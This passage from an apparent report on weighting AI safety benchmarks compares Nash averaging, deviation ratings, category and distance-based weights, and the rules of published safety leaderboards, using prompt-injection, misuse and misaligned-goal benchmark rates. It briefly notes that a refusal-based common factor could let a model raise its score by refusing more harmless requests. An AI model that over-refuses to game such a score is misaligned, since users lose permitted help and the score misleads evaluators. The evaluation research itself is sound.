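| GPT-OSS-20B | .235 | .496 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .295 | .785 |
| GPT-5.4 | .32 | .815 |

Grok 4.20 goes from last place to joint first because it is the only model with an unsafe rate below .50 on AgentDojo, which has most of the weight.

### Copying a test

If someone adds a copy of AgentDojo, the test player gains nothing, because both columns give the same rates. The two columns still get a total probability of .756, and any split of it between them is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues pick the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly and is unique in a game like this one.

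| Test | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | .756 | .378 |
| Copy of AgentDojo | – | .378 |
| ODCV-Bench | .244 | .244 |
| AgentHarm | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 |

Adding any number of copies of a test leaves every model's Nash average unchanged. Under the plain mean, adding two copies of ODCV-Bench was enough to put Claude Opus 4.6 first.

The method also handles copied models. In the original example, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. Each agent gets a weight of 1/3 and a rating of zero. When a second copy of C joins, the two copies get a weight of 1/6 each and all the ratings stay at zero. A plain average would rate B above A, because B usually beats both copies of C while A usually loses to them.

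### What the theorem guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Nash averaging has three properties:

- **Invariance:** adding copies of a model or test changes no ratings.
- **Continuity:** if the scores change slightly, the old equilibrium is still close to being one, so neither player could gain much by departing from it.
- **Interpretability:** the weights are what one would expect in simple cases. For example, if every score is just a model's skill minus a test's difficulty, all the weight goes to the most skilled models and the hardest tests.

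They describe the continuity property as quite weak because the weights can jump. In their example, three agents start in a cycle and one of them gradually gets stronger. All three are rated 0 until its advantage reaches a threshold. Just beyond that point, the strongest agent takes all the weight, and another agent's rating drops straight from 0 to about −1.5.

Exact copies can't cause such a jump, but the invariance guarantee doesn't cover near-copies. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of AgentDojo that gives Qwen 3.5 Plus .52 instead of .50 and every other model the same rate as before. The test player drops the original, which had a weight of .756, and gives the harsher version a weight of .721. Because the two tests are so similar, the scores hardly change, with the leaders' average rising from .466 to .475.

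Near-copies can do much more damage to a plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues give this example, in which higher scores are better:

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Near-copy of Test 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding the near-copy reverses the models' ranking by mean score. But Nash averaging gives Test 1 a weight of .70, Test 3 a weight of .30 and the near-copy a weight of zero, so its result is the same with or without the near-copy. Under Nash averaging, models A and C tie at 85.06, just ahead of B at 85.

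Near-copies that contain random error tend to make the leading models look less safe, as they do under the worst-case rule, because the test player puts more weight on the versions where those models scored badly by chance.

### Atari games and human players

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included a human baseline and programs that learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). Different games use very different scoring units, so the researchers first rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

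Humans tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had seemed better than humans on this benchmark because it contained many games that suited the programs and few that tested specifically human skills. The tie means that humans were strong enough on some of the hardest games for the model player to include them, not that they played as well as the best programs across the 54 games. The researchers also used a standard solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy.

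Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on a similar dataset of eight programs and 54 games. Only four games received any weight, so the ranking ignored the other 50. They then added a human baseline and a program that plays at random, and ran Nash averaging again.

| | Eight programs | With the human and random player |
|---|---|---|
| Games with weight | Assault .36, Boxing .29, Breakout .26, Venture .09 | Montezuma's Revenge .40, Breakout .39, Gopher .17, Asterix .03 |
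| Joint first | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling DQN | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human |

Breakout was the only game that counted both times, and Dueling DQN lost its share of first place even though its scores hadn't changed. Rescaling may explain part of the shift, since a new contestant can change the lowest or highest score in a game. Under the voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues prefer, the order of the original eight contestants hardly changed, and Rainbow beat every other one head to head in both versions.

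They found the same concentration of weight on AgentBench, which tests language models as agents on eight tasks, such as using a database. Nash averaging gave web shopping .865 of the weight, household tasks .135, and the other six tasks none. GPT-4 ranked first on every task except web shopping, but under these weights it only tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The results also depend on how the evaluator rescales the scores. Lanctot and colleagues found that without rescaling, a single Atari game, Skiing, would take all the weight because its scores are large negative numbers. Rescaling also affects the results for unsafe rates, even though they all run from 0 to 1. If the evaluator stretches each column of the five-model matrix so that its lowest rate becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for first and Grok 4.20 comes last.

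### Games with more than two players

In Nash averaging, the test player looks for tests on which models do badly. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, object that this rates models only against the hardest tasks. They want to compare models with one another, so they use a game with three players. Two of them each choose a model, and the third chooses a test. In terms of unsafe rates, the payoffs are:

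payoff to the player who chose A = u(B, t) − u(A, t)

payoff to the player who chose B = u(A, t) − u(B, t)

payoff to the test player = the size of the difference

The test player now earns more from a test that separates the models than from one that they all fail. If the other players choose Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.20, for example, the test player earns .70 by choosing AgentHarm but only .10 by choosing AgentDojo. A harsher scorer that raises every model's rate on a test by the same amount has no effect.

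This game is harder to solve because the players' payoffs are no longer strictly opposed. Such games can have several equilibria that produce different ratings, and choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer protects against copies.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the game of chicken to show the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With the paper's payoffs, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. In the third, which has the highest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If "go straight" is listed twice among each driver's options, a driver who always goes straight can divide the probability between the two copies, which raises the entropy of the first two equilibria. The third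 now has the lowest entropy, so the rule selects a different equilibrium and the ratings change.

*Deviation ratings* avoid the problem by fixing the ratings instead of choosing one equilibrium. They use *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are probability distributions over the players' combined choices. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain on average by always making one particular choice instead. The rating of a choice is the average amount that a player would gain by switching to it permanently:

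rating(a) = average payoff from always choosing a − average payoff at the equilibrium

No rating can be above zero, because a positive one would mean that the player should switch. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium that makes the highest rating as low as possible.
2. Fix every rating that can't go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until every rating is fixed.

Each round is a linear program. Several equilibria may be left at the end, but they all give the same ratings.

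Copying a choice doesn't affect the ratings because the copy repeats a condition already in the problem. It also gives players new ways to divide probability between identical options, but none of these changes what anyone would gain by switching. Marris and colleagues prove this for any number of players and any payoffs. In a two-player game with strictly opposed interests, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

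### Results on language models

Marris and colleagues applied the three-player game to August 2024 results from LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had a different strength, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Marris and colleagues see the tie as reasonable, since choosing between these models requires a further assumption about which strengths matter.

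They also repeated the 2018 Atari analysis with newer programs. In the three-player game, three programs tied for first and humans came seventh, but ranked by plain average, humans came 18th out of 20. Humans shared first place in 2018, so the result depends heavily on which programs take part and on how the game is set up.

Liu and colleagues tested how a related three-player game responds to copied prompts. They took 500 prompts and the answers of 17 language models, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge every pair of answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini itself did badly. Gemini's rank under Elo, the rating system from chess, fell considerably after they added 250 copies. Under their equilibrium ratings, it stayed first even with 500. Gemini was judging its own answers, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, but the experiment shows how differently the two methods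 respond to copies.

To choose an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy*, which accounts for how similar the choices are. Two prompts count as similar if they lead to similar payoffs. If a list contains one copy of prompt A and nine of prompt B, ordinary entropy is highest when B's copies get 90% of the probability between them. Affinity entropy is highest when A gets half and B's copies share the other half.

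Their guarantee covers only exact copies, so they also tested near-copies by adding random noise of up to .01 to the payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts, while the Elo rankings became more and more distorted. But noise of .01 is small for a safety test, because a single answer on a 50-question test changes the score by .02.

Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who keep releasing models designed to score higher. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whatever skill the prompts tested most often. They improved across a wider range of skills under the equilibrium ratings, which shifted weight to tests where the leading models still scored differently. A safety leaderboard with many jailbreak tests and few tests of other risks could benefit from the same incentive to improve broadly.

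### Does Nash averaging suit a safety ranking?

Under Nash averaging, as under a worst-case standard, a model can't reach first place by doing well on easy tests, which is what some safety evaluators want. But under a worst-case standard, each model's score comes from its own worst result, while Nash averaging applies one set of test weights to all models. A test that reveals a serious weakness in one model may therefore get no weight.

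Grok 4.20 carried out 74% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm and still tied for first, because AgentHarm had no weight. It would have tied for first even if it had carried out all of them. Qwen 3.5 Plus has a rate of only 4% on AgentHarm, so the test would still be a poor choice against a mix of the two models.

The equilibrium guarantees a limit on the average unsafe rate only for the mix of the two models. If an operator randomly assigned 66% of tasks to Qwen 3.5 Plus and 34% to Grok 4.20, the average unsafe rate would be at most .466 on any of the four tests. This could be useful if attackers couldn't tell which model they would face. For someone who deploys only Grok 4.20, its worst-case rate of .74 is more relevant.

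The weights also depend on which models and tests are included, and on how the scores are scaled. The table shows what happens to the five-model example after a single change.

| Change | Test weights | First place |
|---|---|---|
| None | AgentDojo .756, ODCV-Bench .244 | Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.20 |
| Withdraw Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo 1 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| Add an invented model | AgentDojo .248, ODCV-Bench .752 | Claude Opus 4.6 and the new model |
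| Rescale each test from 0 to 1 | AgentDojo .337, ODCV-Bench .663 | GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Add a very strict test | Strict test 1 | Grok 4.20 |

The invented model resists every attack in AgentDojo but has a rate of .45 on ODCV-Bench, .10 on AgentHarm and zero on InjecAgent. Adding it makes AgentDojo a less effective choice for the test player, so most of the weight moves to ODCV-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 is safest. Claude rises from fourth place to joint first, though its own results don't change. A developer could exploit this by entering a second model chosen for its effect on the weights. Invariance to copies wouldn't prevent this, because the second model isn't a copy.

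If the scores aren't rescaled, a new model that is less safe than some rival on every test can't change the weights, because the model player would never choose it. To change them, developers would need a model that is safer than the others in some respect, which is harder than entering a slightly worse clone to gain an advantage under the mean win rate. If the scores are rescaled, even a very unsafe model can change the weights by widening the range of scores on a test.

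On the very strict test in the last row, Grok 4.20 has a rate of .97, Qwen 3.5 Plus .98 and the other three models .99. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied was about this strict. The test player puts all the weight on such a test, so differences of one case in a hundred determine the ranking. Rescaling would reduce the test's weight to .53, but it would also stretch those differences across the full range from 0 to 1.

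Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its data and takes control of the weights away from the evaluator. The three-player game handles the very strict test better, because a test that gives every model nearly the same rate earns the test player almost nothing. But the game could still give a lot of weight to a test whose scorer wrongly favours some models, since that test would separate them well. The game also gives little weight to a risk that every model handles equally badly. Such a risk can't help rank the models, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether any of them is safe enough to use.

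Evaluators can still use these games to check a suite. Marris and colleagues suggest using the weights when developing tests, since the weights show which tasks separate the best models. If nearly all the weight falls on one or two safety tests, the leaderboard's makers should examine those tests' prompts and scorers first.

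## Sharing weight among similar tests

Nash averaging derives test weights from the models' results. Suite makers can instead base the weights on what each test measures, so that similar tests share weight and adding a model can't change the weights. The difficulty is deciding which tests are similar.

### Averaging within categories

The common remedy for near-duplicates is to sort the tests into risk categories, average each model's unsafe rates within each category, and then average the categories. Each test's weight is then

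weight of test t = 1 / (number of categories × number of tests in t's category)

Li and colleagues classify AgentDojo and InjecAgent as tests of prompt injection, AgentHarm as a test of misuse, and ODCV-Bench as a test of misaligned goals. Averaging by category cuts prompt injection's share of the total weight from half to a third.

| Model | Plain mean | Three categories | Misaligned goals split in two |
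|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .225 | .217 | .253 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .235 | .222 | .249 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .295 | .227 | .20 |
| GPT-5.4 | .32 | .26 | .255 |
| Grok 4.20 | .4575 | .54 | .573 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first with three categories, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from .07 to .01. The last column splits misaligned goals into two categories and assumes that each half gives the same rates as the whole. Claude then moves from third place to first.

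A leaderboard could easily justify such a split, because ODCV-Bench runs its 40 scenarios with two kinds of prompt, "mandated" and "incentivized", which could be presented as two risks. One extra category is enough to put Claude first here, whereas the plain mean required two added copies of ODCV-Bench.

Moving a test to another category can also change the scores. Half of the 50 InjecAgent cases in the comparison are attempts to steal data, so a suite's makers could reasonably put InjecAgent under privacy. Each of the four categories would then contain one test, and the scores would go back to the plain means.

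Copies within a category can still change which model ranks first. Adding copies of InjecAgent can't move Qwen out of first place under the plain mean, but one copy is enough under category averaging. AgentDojo's share of the injection category falls from a half to a third, so Claude's rate of 1.00 there adds less to its score. Claude's score becomes .171, ahead of Qwen's .189.

### Double counting in composite indicators

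Statisticians face the same problem when they build a *composite indicator*, a single index that combines several measures, often to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that weighting every indicator equally gives more weight to dimensions with more indicators. If two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing gets a weight of w₁ + w₂.

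Index builders have often responded by choosing indicators with low correlations or giving correlated ones less weight. The handbook recommends setting a threshold above which a correlation counts as a sign of double counting, since measures of the same thing will almost always correlate to some degree. But it warns against relying on correlation alone and advises examining the indicators themselves too. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of .88 in 2003. These could be two measures of the same thing, or two different steps in adopting a technology that each deserve full weight.

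The handbook describes weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them. One way to collect them is to give each expert a budget of points to divide among the indicators. This works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists put too much strain on the experts. A suite of 40 safety tests would therefore need to be grouped first. The OECD followed the handbook's steps for its fiscal advocacy index, and an expert group advised on the variables and the weights.

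### Experts' weights depend on the categories too

The choice of categories can affect the weights even when experts set them. Decision researchers have studied the *splitting bias*, in which an attribute gets more total weight when a questionnaire divides it into parts. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) explains this bias by supposing that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little.

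Suppose an expert thinks that misuse, prompt injection and misaligned goals each deserve a third of the weight. A questionnaire splits misaligned goals in two, so the expert starts with a quarter for each of four categories. To match the expert's view, each half of misaligned goals should drop to a sixth. If the expert adjusts only halfway, each half gets .208, and misaligned goals get .417 in total instead of .333. In the five-model example, Claude Opus 4.6 takes first place once misaligned goals get more than .36 of the weight, if the other two categories share the rest equally.

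Jacobi and Hobbs tested their explanation on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee weighted the effects once in a plain list and once in a list organised into groups, and the differences between the two sets of weights fitted the explanation.

*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn that weights averaged over a large group don't describe its individual members and tend towards equal weights. A leaderboard that averaged many experts' weights could therefore end up close to equal weights per category, even if few of the experts wanted that.

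### Tests as points in a space

With categories, two tests either share weight or they don't, so a small disagreement about one test can change the ranking. Berriaud and Wattenhofer replace categories with distances. Each test is a point in a space, similar tests are close together, and a formula turns the positions into weights. They ask that the weights meet five conditions:

- Positivity: every test gets some weight.
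- Symmetry: if two tests could swap places without changing the pattern of distances, they get equal weight.
- Fairness: two tests that are very close together get nearly equal weight.
- Continuity: moving the tests slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a test has almost no effect on the weights of tests far from it.

Without fairness, someone might design a near-copy that takes almost all the weight from the original. Continuity rules out sorting tests into hard categories by a cut-off distance, because a test that crossed the cut-off would suddenly gain or lose weight.

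A natural sixth condition would be that any group of near-copies keeps exactly the weight that the original had. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this conflicts with fairness. Take a suite with one misuse test and one injection test, each with half the weight. Replace the injection test with three near-copies, which must then share that half. The positions of the three copies can lead to different answers:

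| Arrangement of the three injection tests | Weights |
|---|---|
| All equally far apart | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Two much closer to each other than to the third | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 |

In the first arrangement, symmetry requires equal shares of 1/6. In the second, the two closest tests are near-copies, so they count as one test. That test and the third would each get 1/4, leaving the closest two with 1/8 each. These shares stay the same however close together all three tests are, so a tiny change in position could move a test from 1/6 to 1/4, and two almost identical tests could get 1/4 and 1/8.

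Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and drop the sixth condition. Adding a near-copy may then reduce the weight of other tests close to it, but hardly reduces that of distant ones.

### Splitting votes by distance

Their formula treats every location in the space as a voter. Each location within a distance r of at least one test has one vote, which it splits equally among all the tests within r. A test's weight is its share of all the votes:

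weight of t = (1/V) × ∫ 1/n(z) dz, over all locations z within r of t

Here n(z) is the number of tests within r of location z, and V is the total volume of locations that have a vote.

Suppose the tests lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 10, and r = 1. The first two are near-copies.

| Part of the line | Length | Test at 0 | Test at 0.2 | Test at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
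| −0.8 to 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |
| 1 to 1.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – |
| 9 to 11 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Weight | | .262 | .262 | .476 |

The two near-copies get a combined weight of .524, compared with .667 under equal weighting. This formula would give exact copies .50, and the combined weight rises smoothly as the tests move apart, reaching .667 at a distance of 2r.

The same formula can replace the three categories in the five-model example. If the two injection tests are at the same point and every other test is far away, again with r = 1, the scores match the category averages. If the makers now list the two halves of ODCV-Bench as separate tests 0.2 apart, Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first with .221, compared with .223 for Claude Opus 4.6. Splitting the category put Claude well ahead, so the formula offers some protection. But Claude would take first place if the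 halves were more than 0.25 apart.

Calculating the weights exactly can be impractical, because m tests can divide the space into as many as about 2ᵐ separate regions, each within r of a different set of tests. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore estimate them by random sampling. For each test, the algorithm draws k random locations within r, counts the tests within r of each location, and averages 1 divided by that count. It then rescales the averages so that they add up to 1. To get every weight within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

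k ≥ (m² − 1)² / (2ε²m²) × ln(2m/δ)

For an error of at most .01 with 95% confidence, k is about 357,000 for four tests. For 40 tests, it is about 59 million per test. The sampling needs no new answers from any model, so it should take little compute compared with running the tests.

### Dividing the space between tests

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposed a different way to share weight by distance. The method is for training language models on people's choices between answers, where near-identical answers can distort what the model learns. It weights each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. These regions form a Voronoi diagram.

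In one of their examples, the space is a square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | .375 | .34 |
| (1, 0) | .25 | .24 |
| (1, 1) | .375 | .025 |
| Near-copy at (0.9, 1) | – | .395 |

The pair's combined weight rises only from .375 to .42, but the near-copy gets almost all of it. If the near-copy moved towards the original along the same edge, the original's weight would approach zero. Once the two coincided, they would split the weight equally. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object both to this jump and to close neighbours having such different weights.

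The uneven split does little harm in the setting for which Procaccia and colleagues designed the method. They assume that people value similar answers similarly, so it hardly matters which of two near-copies gets more of the weight. Under this assumption, they prove that adding a near-copy barely changes what their weighted training method learns. But tests with similar prompts can give very different results if their scorers differ. On a leaderboard, a suite owner could add a test that has nearly the same prompts as an existing one but a scorer that favours a particular model. The new test could then take most of the original's weight.

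The weights also depend on where the space ends. Here are the results for the three tests on a line:

| Method | Test at 0 | Test at 0.2 | Test at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| Splitting votes, r = 1 | .262 | .262 | .476 |
| Voronoi, space from 0 to 10 | .01 | .50 | .49 |
| Voronoi, space from −1 to 11 | .092 | .417 | .492 |

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated people with different tastes. With the standard training method, adding near-copies changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art. With Voronoi weights, the ratings stayed roughly the same. The experiment illustrates the problem but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't show how common it is.

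### Why a common factor can make things worse

Factor analysis and related methods estimate an unobserved quantity that explains why test results correlate. A leaderboard could rank models by their estimated position on this common factor instead of by an average. This can increase the effect of duplication rather than remove it, because near-duplicate tests correlate strongly with each other and so shift the factor towards what they measure.

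Suppose two tests have a correlation of .3, and a leaderboard weights them by their first principal component, the combination that captures the most variation in the standardised scores. Each test gets half the weight. Adding copies of the first test has this effect:

| Added copies of Test 1 | Combined weight of Test 1 and its copies, equal weighting | Combined weight, first component |
|---|---|---|
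| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .67 | .79 |
| 2 | .75 | .88 |

Such methods minimise the contribution of indicators that don't move with the others, which the OECD handbook lists as a weakness. They would therefore give the least weight to a test of a risk that no other test in the suite covers, whereas a method based on distances between the tests' content would give that test the most.

Four of the eight safety benchmarks studied by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues belong to a factor for how strictly models refuse requests, which has a correlation of .65 with the factor for contextual harm. A single common factor would therefore probably be close to refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, is at the opposite end of the refusal factor from the other three tests, so it would probably get a negative weight. A model could then improve its safety score by refusing more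 harmless requests.

The researchers don't recommend such a score. A one-factor model fitted the data poorly, and they conclude that no single safety ability can summarise the suite. Even the number of factors depended on the method, with one version of a standard check supporting three and another supporting two.

Item response theory has a similar weakness. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model passes an item is

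P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. For models that answer the same items, the ranking by θ depends on a weighted count of the items each one passes, with a as the weight. Ten near-copies of an item therefore add ten terms to the count. They also tend to get high values of a, because the method mistakes their agreement with one another for evidence about ability.

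The method assumes that no items are near-copies. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that answers to different items should be independent once a model's ability is known. This assumption fails if two items also depend on something else, such as a shared prompt, because the answer to one then helps predict the answer to the other even when the model's ability is known.

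Removing items with low discrimination doesn't solve this. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) describes items with zero discrimination (a = 0) as redundant and suggests dropping them. Such items don't help separate models, whereas a near-duplicate of an informative item would have a high a and stay in the suite.

Leaderboards with few models can't estimate these quantities reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions to stabilise the estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Wang and colleagues looked for common factors in the results of 18 models on five variables, but a check that compares the data with random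 numbers supported none.

Item response models can also put AI models that answered different items on the same scale, and they can shorten long tests. Neither use requires one overall safety score.

### Who chooses the distance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the leaderboard's designer, and that choice can change which items are grouped together. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) compared three ways of measuring the similarity of 36 questionnaire items: matching words and phrases, comparing numerical representations of the text, and asking a language model. Each method sorted the items into four groups differently. The language model's groups corresponded most closely to differences in the items' discrimination (p < .001, compared with .017 and .042 for the other two). This suggests that a language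 model may detect overlap that the other methods miss, but a questionnaire is much simpler than a safety test with its own tools, attacks and scorer.

The designer also chooses the radius. For the tests at 0, 0.2 and 10, it has this effect:

| Radius | Combined weight of the near-copies |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | .667 |
| 1 | .524 |
| 5 | .505 |
| 100 | .651 |

Each test gets about a third of the weight if the radius is very small, because all three count as separate, or very large, because all three count as copies of one another. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that averaging the weights over several radii also meets their conditions. Averaging makes the result less dependent on a single radius, but someone still has to choose the range of radii.

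Anyone who knows the radius can also design tests to avoid sharing weight. With r = 1, tests at 0, 2.01 and 4.02 don't overlap, so each counts in full, even if all three measure nearly the same thing. A space with many dimensions has room for many tests that are all just over 2r apart.

Another problem is that spheres of a given size and spacing overlap much less in spaces with many dimensions, and numerical representations of text often have hundreds or thousands. Two tests 0.2 apart with r = 1 share 90% of their votes on a line, about 31% in 100 dimensions and less than 0.2% in 1,000. In the last case, the near-copies would get almost the full .667, so a designer who reused a radius that worked in a small example would get almost no protection. A much larger radius would fix this. With r = 25 in 1,000 dimensions, the near-copies would again share about 90% of their votes, and the test 10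 units away would share almost none with them.

### Distances based on the models' scores

A designer could avoid judging the tests' content by calculating distances from the score matrix. For example, if two tests have a correlation of ρ, the distance between their standardised columns could be √(2 × (1 − ρ)). But the weights would then depend again on which models are being ranked.

In the five-model matrix, this formula puts InjecAgent .03 from AgentHarm, but 1.77 from AgentDojo, the other prompt injection test. It also puts ODCV-Bench close to AgentHarm and InjecAgent, because all three pairs among these tests have correlations above .88. If the three tests shared one weight, AgentDojo would get half the total.

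Most of this pattern again comes from Grok 4.20. Without it, the correlation between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench drops from .88 to −.40, InjecAgent's correlations are undefined, and the three tests no longer form a group. If a developer withdrew a single model, the weight of every test could therefore change.

Score-based distances also give extra weight to bad tests. Random error lowers a test's correlation with all the others, which makes it look distinct. A faulty scorer can have the same effect. Content-based distances avoid this problem, but they still give an unusual test a high weight whether or not it measures an important risk. In the example on a line, the test at 10 gets a weight of .476 only because no other test is near it.

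A designer can combine the two approaches by first deciding how much each risk should count, then using distances only to divide that weight among the tests for that risk. An unusual test then wouldn't take weight from other risks, and splitting a test would change the weights only of tests for the same risk. The method would still depend on a sensible list of risks, and someone would have to settle the list and the weights before seeing the models' results.

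Berriaud and Wattenhofer's theoretical paper doesn't apply the formula to a real benchmark, and there seems to be no published trial on a safety suite. Researchers could start by adding paraphrases of existing tests to a suite, keeping the scorers the same, and checking whether the ranking changes less with the formula's weights than with equal weights. In a harder trial, one team would choose the distance and radius, and then another team would try to write tests that get around them.

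## What published safety leaderboards do about repeated tests

Published safety rankings use much simpler methods than similarity weights. Five document their rules well enough to check: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, the Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. None of the five has a formal step that finds overlapping tests and reduces their weight.

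### What each ranking combines

HELM Safety, run by Stanford, ranks language models on five tests. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam test whether a model will help with something harmful. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model can lose points by refusing too much. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues take the plain mean of the five scores (*HELM Safety*, 2024). They chose the tests after surveying existing benchmarks, and wanted each test to emphasise a distinct risk. By their own list, however, four of the five tests cover violence, three cover discrimination, and two cover each of sexual content, deception, fraud and harassment.

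Stanford also hosts AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of prompts it appropriately refuses. Every prompt has equal weight, so risks with more prompts count for more.

Both leaderboards are now frozen because HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers still maintain the code, but according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, they will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

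TrustLLM sorts more than 30 datasets into six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Its published totals match the unweighted mean of the six dimension scores, so adding a dataset to one dimension can change models' scores on that dimension but can't raise its share of the total above a sixth.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) chooses six tests for its dashboard's Risk Index and runs the models itself. The index averages the six results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The tests have low correlations with general capability, which guards against safetywashing (presenting capability gains as safety progress). But two tests that each have a low correlation with capability can still be near-duplicates.

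The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies instead of individual models. The institute picks 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know well, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

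The index comes out twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected TrustLLM and CAIS results in mid-May, when both covered recent models such as GPT-5.5.

| Ranking | Rule | Can a copied test change the order? | Can an added model change the order of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Mean of five tests | Yes | No |
| AIR-Bench | Mean over all prompts | Yes, because its prompts count again | No |
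| TrustLLM | Mean of six dimensions | Yes, but a copied dataset affects only its own dimension | No |
| CAIS Risk Index | Mean of six tests | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' grades, averaged over six domains | A copied domain can, and a copied indicator might | No, if reviewers follow the absolute standards |

The last column shows the main benefit of using means instead of mean win rates. HELM Safety has used means since its launch in November 2024, and Stanford's newer leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic also report mean scores. HELM's developers dropped mean win rate because it depends on which other models are compared and is sensitive to small differences in scores, not because of duplicate tests.

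### HELM Safety with the bias test repeated

The AI Safety Index reproduces HELM Safety's results as of May 31, 2026, the day before the freeze. Higher scores are safer here.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | .99 | 1.00 | .94 | .99 | .97 |
| GPT-5.5 | .99 | 1.00 | .96 | .98 | .94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .94 | 1.00 | .99 | .94 | .94 |
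| Grok 4.3 | .91 | .98 | .63 | .89 | .96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .93 | .00 | .94 | .75 |
| GLM 5.1 | .80 | .81 | 1.00 | .99 | .46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .68 | .98 | .49 | .98 | .90 |
| Mistral Large | .47 | .91 | .14 | .90 | .94 |

The next table shows the means recalculated to three decimals, followed by the means for altered versions of the suite. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in Stanford's results. The final column averages the three tests of harmful requests into one score, so the suite has three equally weighted parts.

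| Model | Five tests | One added copy of BBQ | Three added copies of BBQ | Harmful-request tests merged |
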